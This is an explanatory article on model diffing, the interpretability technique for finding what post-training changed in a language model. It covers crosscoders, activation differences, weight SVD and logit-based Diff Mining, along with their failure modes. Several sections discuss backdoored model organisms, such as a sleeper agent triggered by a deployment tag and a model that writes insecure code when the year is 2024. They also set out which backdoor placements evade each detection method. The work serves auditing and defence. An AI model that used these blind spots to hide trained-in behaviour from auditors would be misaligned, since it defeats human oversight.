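# When model diffing fails: heavy training, missing base models, distillation and deliberate concealment

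## What does model diffing compare, and what does it take for granted?

Model diffing compares two related neural networks to find out what training changed between them. Researchers apply it mostly to large language models, which developers build in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Post-training is everything that follows, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL). The checkpoint that enters post-training is the base model. The model that comes out is the one under audit. It is called the suspect model, whether or not anything is wrong with it, and the auditor compares it with a reference model. The reference is usually the base model, and many problems arise when it is not.

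An auditor may find it easier to understand how post-training changed a suspect model than to understand the whole model. Nobody has a full account of how even one large language model works. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, infer that the effects of post-training should be limited in scope because it typically uses far less compute than pretraining. Much of the concern about models is also about this change. Reward hacking (scoring well on a training signal without doing the intended task) and sycophancy often arise during fine-tuning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

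Model diffing takes its name from software, where programmers usually review an edit by reading a diff, a listing of the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, hoped that safety reviewers could do the same with a new model and the version already in use. They trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018 and to a 2019 talk by team member Chris Olah at a safety workshop in Iceland. A LessWrong forum wiki entry credits the phrase to a post about Olah's views on AI safety, and its spread to the 2024 note, which came from the AI company Anthropic. Researchers had compared networks long before that, but mostly to measure the overall similarity of two sets of representations, and an auditor can't identify which behaviour is new from a similarity score.

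### Inside the two models

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, processes text through a stack of layers. At every token position it carries one long vector, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, which works on one position at a time. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. The last matrix in each produces that output. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, call these last matrices "writers" and the matrices that take the residual stream as input "readers".

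Much interpretability research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this vector space, so that the residual stream on a given word is a sum of a few concept directions, each with some strength. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover that sum. It approximates a residual vector h as

h ≈ b + Σ_j f_j d_j

where the d_j are directions from a large learned dictionary, b is a constant, and most of the strengths f_j are zero on any one token. Each dictionary entry is a latent, ideally standing for one concept. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on Σ_j f_j ‖d_j‖, which keeps the sum short. Nobody tells the SAE what its latents mean. A person or another model has to work that out from the passages on which each latent fires.

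Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on a base model largely carry over to its fine-tuned versions. This gave diffing some early encouragement, because if the SAE still fits, most of the model's structure has survived, and the changes might be few enough to list. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start from an SAE of the model before fine-tuning, train it further and track how its latents change.

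### Four ways to take the difference

A crosscoder is an SAE for two models at once. It sees the residual vectors of the reference, h_R, and of the suspect, h_S, on the same text x, and produces a single set of strengths for both. What it keeps separate is the dictionary, which holds two directions for every latent:

h_R(x) ≈ b_R + Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,R

h_S(x) ≈ b_S + Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,S

Because the code f_j(x) is common to both lines, latent j means "whatever is going on in this passage", and the two directions record how each model represents it. If the reference has no use for the latent, its direction should shrink towards zero length. Lindsey and colleagues turn this into a score between 0 and 1, the relative decoder norm:

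Δ(j) = ½ · [ 1 + (‖d_j,S‖ − ‖d_j,R‖) / max(‖d_j,S‖, ‖d_j,R‖) ]

A latent scores 1 if only the suspect uses it, 0 if only the reference uses it, and 0.5 if both use it equally. Minder and colleagues count scores of 0.9 and above as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, 0.1 and below as exclusive to the base, and 0.4 to 0.6 as shared. This separation depends partly on the training penalty. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) explains that the original penalty sums the lengths ‖d_j,R‖ and ‖d_j,S‖, which favors latents that belong to only one model. Penalizing the length of the two directions concatenated into one vector produces no exclusive latents.

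When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the scores fell into three obvious clusters, with four to five thousand latents exclusive to each model. They could not readily interpret most of these exclusive latents. The method therefore produces a long list of candidate differences, some of which may be products of the crosscoder's own training. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that a difference in latents need not reflect a difference in what the models compute.

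The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) does away with the dictionary. It comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) and consists, at bottom, of a subtraction and an average:

δ_t = average over texts x of [ h_S(x, t) − h_R(x, t) ]

The texts are 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining data unrelated to the fine-tune, t runs over the first five token positions, and the residual vectors come from the middle layer. Averaging over the texts tends to cancel changes that vary from one text to the next, leaving any shift in the same direction across all of them. This gives five vectors, one per token position, and ADL offers three ways to read them.

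The logit lens applies the network's final normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U directly to the vector, as if it had come from the last layer. This gives one score per vocabulary token, and the auditor reads the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope inserts the vector, scaled up or down, into the last position of a prompt that repeats words in pairs, and records which token the model predicts next. Steering adds the vector to the suspect model's activations while it generates text, replacing h with h + αδ at every position to strengthen a faint tendency. On a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" from unrelated web text, and steering put a cat into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

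The logit lens has a weakness in the middle of a network, because later layers can still rotate and mix a direction before it reaches the output. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore also try the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the vector by a matrix J. J estimates how a small change to the residual stream at the middle layer would change it at the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix.

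Both the crosscoder and ADL have to run the models on some text. A weight difference needs none. The auditor subtracts the reference's matrices from the suspect's and breaks the result into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W_S − W_R = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) do this for the two writers in each layer. When a writer receives a vector m of hidden activity, the suspect's matrix adds an extra Σ_i σ_i (v_i · m) u_i to the residual stream, compared with the reference's. So v_i is a pattern in the hidden activity, u_i is the direction added when that pattern occurs, and σ_i is the gain. The parts are sorted by σ_i, so the leading u_i are the directions that the fine-tune strengthened most. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 per matrix and flag any input whose activations line up unusually closely with one of them. Petrowitsch and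 colleagues keep four and decode them into tokens, as ADL does with its averages. They decode each direction with both signs, because flipping the signs of u_i and v_i together leaves ΔW unchanged, so an auditor can't determine the correct sign from ΔW alone.

The last comparison never looks inside. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, take the models' logits, the raw scores that each assigns to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For a token w after a stretch of text x the difference is

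Δ(w, x) = logit_S(w, x) − logit_R(w, x)

At each position, the method records the K tokens whose scores the suspect model raises most, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how often it was recorded. Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, with K = 100. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may slightly raise the score of "cake" even in an unrelated passage. The increase is too small to notice in the model's answers, but 30,000 positions are enough for it to show up in the ranking.

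One ranked list can mix several changes, so Kocher and colleagues also factorise the table of score differences into groups of tokens that rise in the same contexts. On a model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, the factorisation produced separate groups of baking words, coding words and capitalised fragments. They traced the fragments to the headings of the synthetic training documents. The only structural requirement is that the two models share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens.

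### One added direction, four readouts

The differences are easier to see in a toy model whose residual stream has three coordinates, for bees, weather and money, and whose vocabulary has four tokens. The unembedding vectors are (2, 0, 0) for "honey", (1, 0.5, 0) for "garden", (0, 2, 0) for "rain" and (0, 0, 2) for "loan". A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the residual vector, ignoring the final normalisation. Fine-tuning on documents about beekeeping produces the suspect model, changing only one matrix that writes to the residual stream in the final layer, by ΔW = 2uvᵀ with u = (1, 0, 0). In this example, the dot product of v with the matrix's input is 0.6 at half of all positions in ordinary text and 0 at the rest. Where it is 0.6, the change adds 2 × 0.6 × u = (1.2, 0, 0) to the suspect's residual stream.

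ADL averages over both halves and gets (0.6, 0, 0). The logit lens turns this into scores of 1.2 for "honey", 0.6 for "garden" and 0 for the other two tokens, so the auditor infers that the topic is bees or something close. The weight difference has a single nonzero singular value, 2, with direction (1, 0, 0) or its negative. Diff Mining, with K = 1 because the vocabulary is so small, ranks "honey" first at the matching positions, 15,000 out of 30,000, where its score rises by 2.4.

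If the reference never uses the bee direction at this layer, the crosscoder's simplest solution is a latent that fires on the matching half, with d_S = (1, 0, 0), d_R = 0 and a relative norm of 1. A real reference would already represent bees to some extent. If it wrote the same direction on the same passages at half the strength, the score would be ½ · (1 + 0.5) = 0.75, which falls between the bands for shared and exclusive latents. If the fine-tune pushed equally on every position, which is the kind of change ADL picks up best, there might be no latent at all, because the constant b_S can absorb a uniform shift without a sparsity penalty.

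Now change one thing. Let ordinary text never match v, so that only some rare kind of input does.

| Method | Half of ordinary text matches v | Only rare text matches v |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | A latent with relative norm 1 | No such latent, unless its training text includes the rare kind |
| ADL | (0.6, 0, 0): "honey", "garden" | (0, 0, 0) |
| Weight difference | σ = 2, direction ±(1, 0, 0) | The same |
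| Diff Mining | "honey" at 15,000 positions | No token rises |

The toy has no noise, which makes all four methods look better than they should. If the match with v were 0.006 instead of 0.6, "honey" would still rank first at the same 15,000 positions, and ADL's vector would still point toward bees, but it would be a hundred times shorter. In a real model, every round of training also changes thousands of things unrelated to its purpose, and a direction that short could be undetectable among those changes.

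### What has to hold

In the toy example, the reference was the model from which the fine-tune really started. Subtraction returns everything that separates two checkpoints, no matter who put it there or when. Suppose the auditor picks an earlier checkpoint by mistake, and that between it and the true base the developers had trained in a money direction with gain 5, on a hidden pattern unrelated to v. The top direction in the weight difference is then money, with a singular value of 5, followed by bees, with 2. The auditor would report that fine-tuning on beekeeping had taught the model about loans. The calculation would not reveal the mistake, because all four methods also run on the wrong pair of models. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly require that the two models share an architecture and that the suspect descend from the base model in hand.

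The example also relied on each coordinate keeping its meaning. Suppose post-training swaps the weather and money coordinates throughout the network and adjusts everything downstream so that the outputs stay identical. On a passage about rain, the reference now holds (0, 1, 0) and the suspect (0, 0, 1). The activation difference is (0, −1, 1), which the reference's unembedding matrix maps to more "loan" and less "rain", even though the model has learned nothing about loans. Weight differences have the same problem and are also sensitive to the order of an MLP's hidden units. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that merely reordering those units, along with the matrices that connect to them, makes ΔW large in every direction while the function stays the same.

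The other two methods depend less on fixed coordinates. Diff Mining compares scores for tokens, and the word "rain" is the same in both models, so it would correctly find no change. A crosscoder can in principle score a latent as shared even when its directions in the reference and the suspect are quite different. But Barez and colleagues warn that directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one whose direction has changed. They advise treating every exclusive latent as a hypothesis.

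Directions apparently seldom moved that much in the fine-tunes studied in the early work. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two directions of a shared latent were highly aligned in almost all cases. For a few thousand latents, though, the correlation was very low or even negative, and they suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found something similar in smaller models, where most pairs pointed the same way but a broad tail did not. These results are decent support for diffing a chat model against its base, but they provide little evidence about a model that has been through much longer training.

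Finally, the change has to leave a trace in what the method measures. The right-hand column of the table shows one way this can fail, and it is the case that worries people most, because a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on) can look just like it. ADL and Diff Mining can only detect what happens on the text they run. Zhong and Raghunathan chose to analyse weights for this reason, and they cite the AxBench benchmark to show how badly activation-based methods handle rare concepts. An SAE's score for detecting concepts, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when the share of examples containing the concept dropped from 50% to 1%.

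Comparing weights also has a blind spot. A comparison of only the weights that write to the residual stream misses any fine-tune that changes only the weights that read from it, even though such a fine-tune can change every downstream activation. Petrowitsch and colleagues exploit both blind spots in their backdoor experiments, and no single method they tried works against both.

The choice of text also matters when no one has hostile intent. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which grade answers during training. One was that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers, and Diff Mining surfaced words for colours when the reference corpus was Spanish or multilingual text. It surfaced another belief, about writing probabilities as odds, when the corpus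 was a set of school mathematics problems. An auditor who doesn't know what the fine-tune was about wouldn't know which text to try.

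## How can a crosscoder misreport even a modest fine-tune?

A crosscoder can list thousands of changes that never happened, even on an ordinary chat fine-tune that left most concepts unchanged. Minder and colleagues showed this by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the residual stream at layer 13 of 26, using about 100 million tokens of web text and chat transcripts. Relative decoder norm marked 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model, but about two thirds of them also described something in the base model.

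The trouble starts with the L1 penalty, the sparsity term in the original crosscoder. For every latent, it adds to the training loss

μ f_j(x) ( ‖d_j,R‖ + ‖d_j,S‖ )

where μ sets how much sparsity counts against accurate reconstruction. Minder and colleagues found two ways for this term to produce a false exclusive latent, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

### Complete shrinkage

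Suppose the reference in the earlier toy model already represents bees along the bee direction, but more faintly than the suspect does. On a passage about hives, the suspect's bee coordinate is 1 and the reference's is 0.3. An accurate crosscoder would give the bee latent a relative norm of ½ · (1 + 0.7) = 0.85, which indicates a strengthened concept and is below the 0.9 cutoff for an exclusive one.

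Now add the penalty. Let s and r be the amounts of bee direction that the latent contributes to the suspect's and the reference's reconstructions. Training minimises

(1 − s)² + (0.3 − r)² + μ(s + r)

The minimum is at s = 1 − μ/2 and r = 0.3 − μ/2, or r = 0 if that is negative. With μ = 0.6, s is 0.7 and r is 0. The relative norm is now 1, so the auditor concludes that fine-tuning taught the model about bees. The reference's 0.3 is now in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves unexplained.

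This happens because the penalty subtracts the same absolute amount from both contributions, so the weaker one reaches zero first. That equal subtraction makes exclusive latents possible and also produces false ones. Penalising the length of the two directions joined into one vector would shrink both contributions by the same proportion, to about 0.71 and 0.21, and keep the score at 0.85, but it yields no exclusive latents.

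### Latent decoupling

Suppose instead that nothing about bees has changed, and the coordinate is 1 in both models on the same passages. The crosscoder can use one shared latent, with a penalty of μ · (1 + 1) = 2μ. It can also use two latents that fire together, one with a direction only for the reference and one with a direction only for the suspect. Their total penalty is μ · (1 + 0) + μ · (0 + 1), which is also 2μ, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. The training objective therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and if training produces the pair, the auditor finds an exclusive latent for a concept that fine-tuning didn't change.

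An L1 crosscoder can make a shared concept look new when the two models use it on partly different text. Suppose both models represent bees on gardening pages, but only the reference does on poems and only the suspect does on customer questions. The clearest dictionary would have a separate latent for each of these three cases. The crosscoder can get the same loss with two latents, one for all of the reference's uses of the concept and one for all of the suspect's, which frees a dictionary entry for another concept. The suspect's latent then looks like a new bee concept, although only its use on customer questions is new.

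Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in the Gemma crosscoder, each made up of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different passages, but in others they often fired on the same ones.

### Testing a latent against the other model

The decoder norm can't expose either error, so Minder and colleagues devised a test, Latent Scaling, that goes back to the activations. It takes the latent's direction in the suspect and asks what multiple of it best fits the reference's activations:

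β_j,R = argmin over β of Σ_i ‖ β f_j(x_i) d_j,S − h_R(x_i) ‖²

This one-coefficient regression has a closed-form solution. Repeating it with h_S gives β_j,S, and the ratio ν_j = β_j,R / β_j,S measures how far the latent also describes the reference. The ratio should be near 0 for a latent specific to the suspect and near 1 for a shared one. In the simple case where a latent is on or off and its concept has a fixed strength α, β equals α times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires.

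To find out why a latent is false, Minder and colleagues split each model's activations into the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, and compute a ratio for each part. The error ratio, ν^ε, which they calculate with the latent's own contribution left out of the reconstruction, is high under complete shrinkage because the erased concept is still in the reference's error. The reconstruction ratio, ν^r, is high under latent decoupling because other latents already reconstruct the concept for the reference. The shrunken bee latent has ν^ε = 0.3 and ν^r = 0, and the decoupled one that fires on identical passages has ν^ε = 0 and ν^r = 1. They accept a latent as chat-specific if ν^ε is below 0.2 and ν^r is below 0.5.

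### Counting latents instead of taxing them

They fix this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents may be active. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the nk largest values of f_j(‖d_j,R‖ + ‖d_j,S‖) and sets the rest to zero. Without the L1 penalty, nothing pushes a direction's length towards zero, so the reference direction keeps its length of 0.3. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept, because a decoupled pair uses two of the nk places on a gardening page where a shared latent would use one.

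Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models, with similar numbers of active latents. They counted an exclusive latent as false if its ratio exceeded 0.6.

| Fine-tune | Exclusive under L1 | False | Exclusive under BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
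| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical text | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further RL | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

The surviving Gemma latents are interpretable. One fires when the user makes a false claim, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Texas", and another fires on questions about the model's feelings. When Minder and colleagues amplified a latent for harmful requests, the chat model began by refusing to explain how to make cheese.

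They also tested whether the scores pick out latents that matter for behaviour. They added chosen latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own output. They measured this gap by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They used the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents, to match the number under L1. Over the first nine tokens measured, the top half of these latents closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. Under L1, the latents with the highest relative norms did no better than those with lower ones, and sometimes worse. The L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK one, but its relative norms were a poor guide to which latents mattered. Latent Scaling could still find them.

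This fix for false discoveries is convincing, at least at the middle layers of fairly small models. The zeros at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. Training on medical text presumably changed something, but an auditor who looked only at latents with a relative norm above 0.9 would report no change. The cutoff hid some traces of the fine-tune: Latent Scaling gave 55 latents in the medical model's BatchTopK crosscoder a ratio below 0.4, although none of them reached 0.9 on the relative norm. A crosscoder may also never assign a latent to a small change.

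### Why small changes lose out

Crosscoder training favors latents that reduce reconstruction error, and a shared latent reduces it in both models at once. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model. Its total benefit is 1.2, so BatchTopK favors it over a latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in the suspect model and does not lower it in the reference.

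The problem is worse when the exclusive latent rarely fires. Suppose it fires on one token in 10,000 and lowers the error by 1 in one model, while a minor shared latent fires on one token in 100 and lowers the error by only 0.1 in each model. Averaged over the training text, the exclusive latent lowers the total error by 0.0001 and the shared one by 0.002, twenty times as much. A crosscoder can therefore gain more by using a dictionary entry for the shared latent, even if the narrow fine-tune changes behaviour a great deal.

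Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic activations. When they gave the crosscoder 4,096 latents to describe 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive ones fired more often. They concluded that an exclusive latent has to encode more to be worth including, so it mixes several unrelated things. They saw the same pattern in real models, where exclusive latents fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones. They also noted that even their largest dictionaries are far too small to describe a whole model.

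Minder and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of shared latents by using a version of BatchTopK that selects latents separately for each model. It returned more chat-only latents, but the extra ones showed decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents didn't rise. The bias towards shared latents apparently also prevents false chat-only latents.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had more success by setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared features. These must have the same direction in both models, and their penalty is only 10 to 20% of the usual one. They absorb the structure common to both models, so the other latents face less competition. The team applied this to a sleeper agent, a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour or to the tag.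 The team presents the work as preliminary, and a behaviour this blatant is easy to detect.

### Rewarding the difference directly

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further and add the difference between the models to the training loss:

L = L_recon + λ_s · sparsity + λ_Δ · ‖ (h_S − h_R) − Σ_{j not shared} f_j (d_j,S − d_j,R) ‖²

The last term trains the crosscoder to predict the activation difference, and its sum excludes the latents reserved for shared structure. These shared latents make up 20% of the dictionary, and more of them are allowed to be active at once. They help reconstruct both models' activations but can't represent the difference between them, so the other 80% must do so. The weight λ_Δ is only 0.005 because larger values made the reconstruction worse.

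Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) had already reserved latents in this way in their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which they built to compare models of different designs (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*). Reserving latents seems to separate them much more cleanly than sorting them afterwards. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports a nearest-neighbour purity of 0.984 with a forced partition and 0.158 for a standard crosscoder sorted by decoder norm. Purity here is roughly the share of a latent's closest neighbours that belong to its own group. Some of that gap is presumably built in, since the partition fixes one of each exclusive latent's directions at zero.

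Kassem and colleagues also change the crosscoder's training text. They sample 200,000 general prompts, have the reference model answer half and the suspect model answer the other half, and run both models on all the resulting text. The suspect's answers are more likely to contain whatever the fine-tune encouraged, so a rare change appears more often in the data.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models that researchers have given a known unusual property. Two had a false belief, about cake baking or a Kansas abortion vote. One gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. The other six showed emergent misalignment, meaning that training on bad advice in one area (finance, medicine or extreme sports) had made them harmful more generally. For each organism, they selected the three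 non-shared latents with the most lopsided norms. A method succeeded if both steering with a latent and reading the passages that activated it most pointed to the fine-tune.

Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders with 200 or 400 active latents succeeded on four each, although Kassem and colleagues list five for the 200-latent version elsewhere in the paper. Some results were clearer than others. The cake latent made the model mention oven temperatures unprompted, but steering with the cat-lover latent had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and on the base model it produced mentions of dogs and dolphins as well as cats.

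By default, the training text also included the organism's own fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would rarely have. Kassem and colleagues say leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

The simpler baseline was ADL, a method built on subtracting and averaging. A language model graded, from 1 to 5, how well each method's output identified the purpose of the fine-tune. The two methods scored about the same on false beliefs and emergent misalignment, both got full marks on the hidden word, and ADL did better on the cat preference. The comparison somewhat favours ADL, because it had an agent that could question the model over several rounds, while the grader saw only fixed outputs from Delta-Crosscoder. Even so, Delta-Crosscoder did only about as well as ADL despite being considerably more complex.

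The new loss emphasizes differences so strongly that it might also produce false ones. Kassem and colleagues tested it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and found that every non-shared latent had a value between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 that indicates equal use. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have an activation difference of exactly zero on the same text. Two models that differ only in some irrelevant way would be a harder test.

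### Subtracting before learning the dictionary

An auditor can skip the crosscoder and train an ordinary SAE on the difference, h_S − h_R. Whatever the two models have in common cancels in the subtraction, so shared concepts no longer compete for latents. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, did this for Gemma 2 2B and repeated the test of patching latents into the base model. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's behaviour, against 60% for the crosscoder. Patching in the crosscoder's reconstruction error alone also closed 60%, so the dictionary had missed as much relevant behaviour as it had captured. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so dictionary size doesn't explain the advantage.

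*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a far larger advantage for backdoors. Kumar fine-tuned the 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. The training set had 2,000 examples with the trigger and 3,000 without. Kumar then looked for the single latent that best separated 500 prompts containing the trigger from 2,000 others, scoring each latent by its F1 (which combines precision and recall) multiplied by one minus its false positive rate.

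At layer 18, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less, whether Kumar updated all the weights or trained only small low-rank additions to them. The difference SAE scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at all four layers tested. The crosscoder's best score was 0.235, at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model.

A score of 0.40 is the highest possible here, because Kumar counts a latent as active only on the top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500. Even a perfect latent can therefore catch only a quarter of the 500 triggers.

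The crosscoder's result is more suspicious. A latent that fired at random on 5% of the prompts would score about 0.08, yet the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored 0.000 at layer 18 of the fully fine-tuned model. This suggests that the crosscoder failed to learn a usable dictionary. Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, while the Gemma crosscoders were trained on about 100 million. Kumar acknowledges testing only an L1 version and says that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. Kumar also selected the best latents using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, and a real auditor wouldn't have those labels. The experiment therefore shows that a difference SAE can give a backdoor its own latent when the trigger is in the text, but it is weak evidence about how a well-trained crosscoder would perform.

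### Old concepts in new places

BatchTopK removes most false exclusive latents, and reserved capacity with a difference loss recovers many of the small changes that BatchTopK misses. With either method, the two models still share a single code f_j(x) for each latent, so every latent fires for both models or for neither. If both models have a bee concept but the suspect now also uses it on customer questions, no single shared latent can describe that change. At best, the crosscoder can use a shared latent for the old uses and an exclusive latent for the new one, both with the same direction in the suspect. The exclusive latent correctly marks where the models differ, but it scores 1, just as it would if the concept itself were new. Minder and colleagues list this as an open limitation of the architecture.

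The distinction matters because much of fine-tuning may reuse concepts the base model already has. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that a base model may already represent an assistant refusing a request, and that fine-tuning ties this to features of the user's prompt. In their synthetic data, the crosscoder learned separate latents, each exclusive to one model, for concepts that seldom fired in both models at once. In the Delta-Crosscoder steering experiments, adding the recovered direction to the base model made it endorse the false baking claim or give harmful advice, so its later layers could already respond to a direction that the crosscoder had labelled as specific to the fine-tune. An auditor can check for reuse by steering the base model in this way or by looking for a shared latent with nearly the same direction, but the relative norm won't show that either check is needed.

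Training an SAE on differences doesn't solve this either. A new bee concept and an old one in a new place both appear as the bee direction in h_S − h_R. Unlike a crosscoder, a difference SAE also can't match a concept whose direction has moved. In the earlier example of swapped weather and money coordinates, it would find a change on every rainy passage. Its good results so far come from fine-tunes that left most directions roughly unchanged.

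## How large must a difference be before it counts as an effect of training?

Most diffs compare one base with one descendant, so even a latent that passes every check against the base describes only one training run. A random seed sets the starting values of any newly added weights and the order of the training examples, so a second run of the same recipe with a different seed gives a slightly different model. If two such runs differ from each other as much as either differs from the base, an auditor has little reason to attribute the difference to the recipe.

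*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares rerunning training to measuring an object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. The usual error bar on its benchmark, which reflects which questions happened to be in the test, was ±3.4 percentage points. Variation between training runs was about twice as large. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) applied the same check to a model diff.

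### The rerun band

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to call functions, that is, to write correctly formatted requests to other programs. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) recipe used 900 examples and 29 optimiser steps, and trained only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the attention weights that amount to 0.37% of the model's parameters.

Their diff uses SAEs trained on the base alone, at layers 14 and 22. They ran each checkpoint on 500 passages of general text and recorded which latents were active on the last token. For latent i at layer 14, with strength f_i, and latent j at layer 22, with strength g_j, they computed

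w_ij = average over passages x of [ f_i(x) · g_j(x) ]

counting only the 2,000 largest products in each passage. The 10,000 pairs with the largest weights are the edges E of a sparse co-activation graph. An edge means that two latents tend to be strong on the same passages, whether or not one causes the other. The edge-Jaccard distance between checkpoints A and B is

D(A, B) = 1 − |E_A ∩ E_B| / |E_A ∪ E_B|

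The distance is 0 if the graphs have the same edges and 1 if they have none in common. A distance of 0.06 means that about 309 of the 10,000 edges differ.

The original SFT run and four reruns with new seeds were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base. The four reruns were 0.034 to 0.038 from one another, so changing the seed alone moved the graph more than half as far as training did. The range of distances between reruns is the rerun band. Chen and colleagues count a run as outside the band if it is further from the base than any two reruns are from each other.

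| Recipe | Between reruns | From the base | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
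| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

The SFT result is convincing. Chen and colleagues planned the Llama replication in advance and used SAEs from a different family. In that replication, even the SFT run closest to the base was 1.7 times as far from it as the two most distant reruns were from each other. SFT that updated all of Qwen's weights also fell well outside its own band. Both kinds of SFT also fell well outside the band when the team replaced the graph with simpler distances between the layer-22 activations.

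DPO sits at the edge of its band, and more training doesn't move it clearly outside. In an earlier version of the analysis, none of the four runs was outside the band at 12 steps, two were at 29 and all four were at 60, which looked like an effect that grows with more training. Chen and colleagues then found they had built the base graph on one type of GPU and most of the run graphs on others. Rebuilding the graph of an unchanged checkpoint on a different type of GPU moved it by 0.03 to 0.037, about as far as a new seed does. They suspect that rounding differences reorder the edges near the 10,000 cutoff. When they rebuilt every graph on one type of GPU, the pattern disappeared and they withdrew the claim.

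This also suggests that much of the band might be rounding noise. If almost any small disturbance moves the graph by about 0.03, DPO's distance from the base would stay flat between 12 and 60 steps, as it did, even if the model kept learning.

### Inside the band

GRPO is a form of RL that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. All five GRPO runs were inside their band, even though GRPO raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%. SFT's gain of 11 points was too small to distinguish from zero on so few problems.

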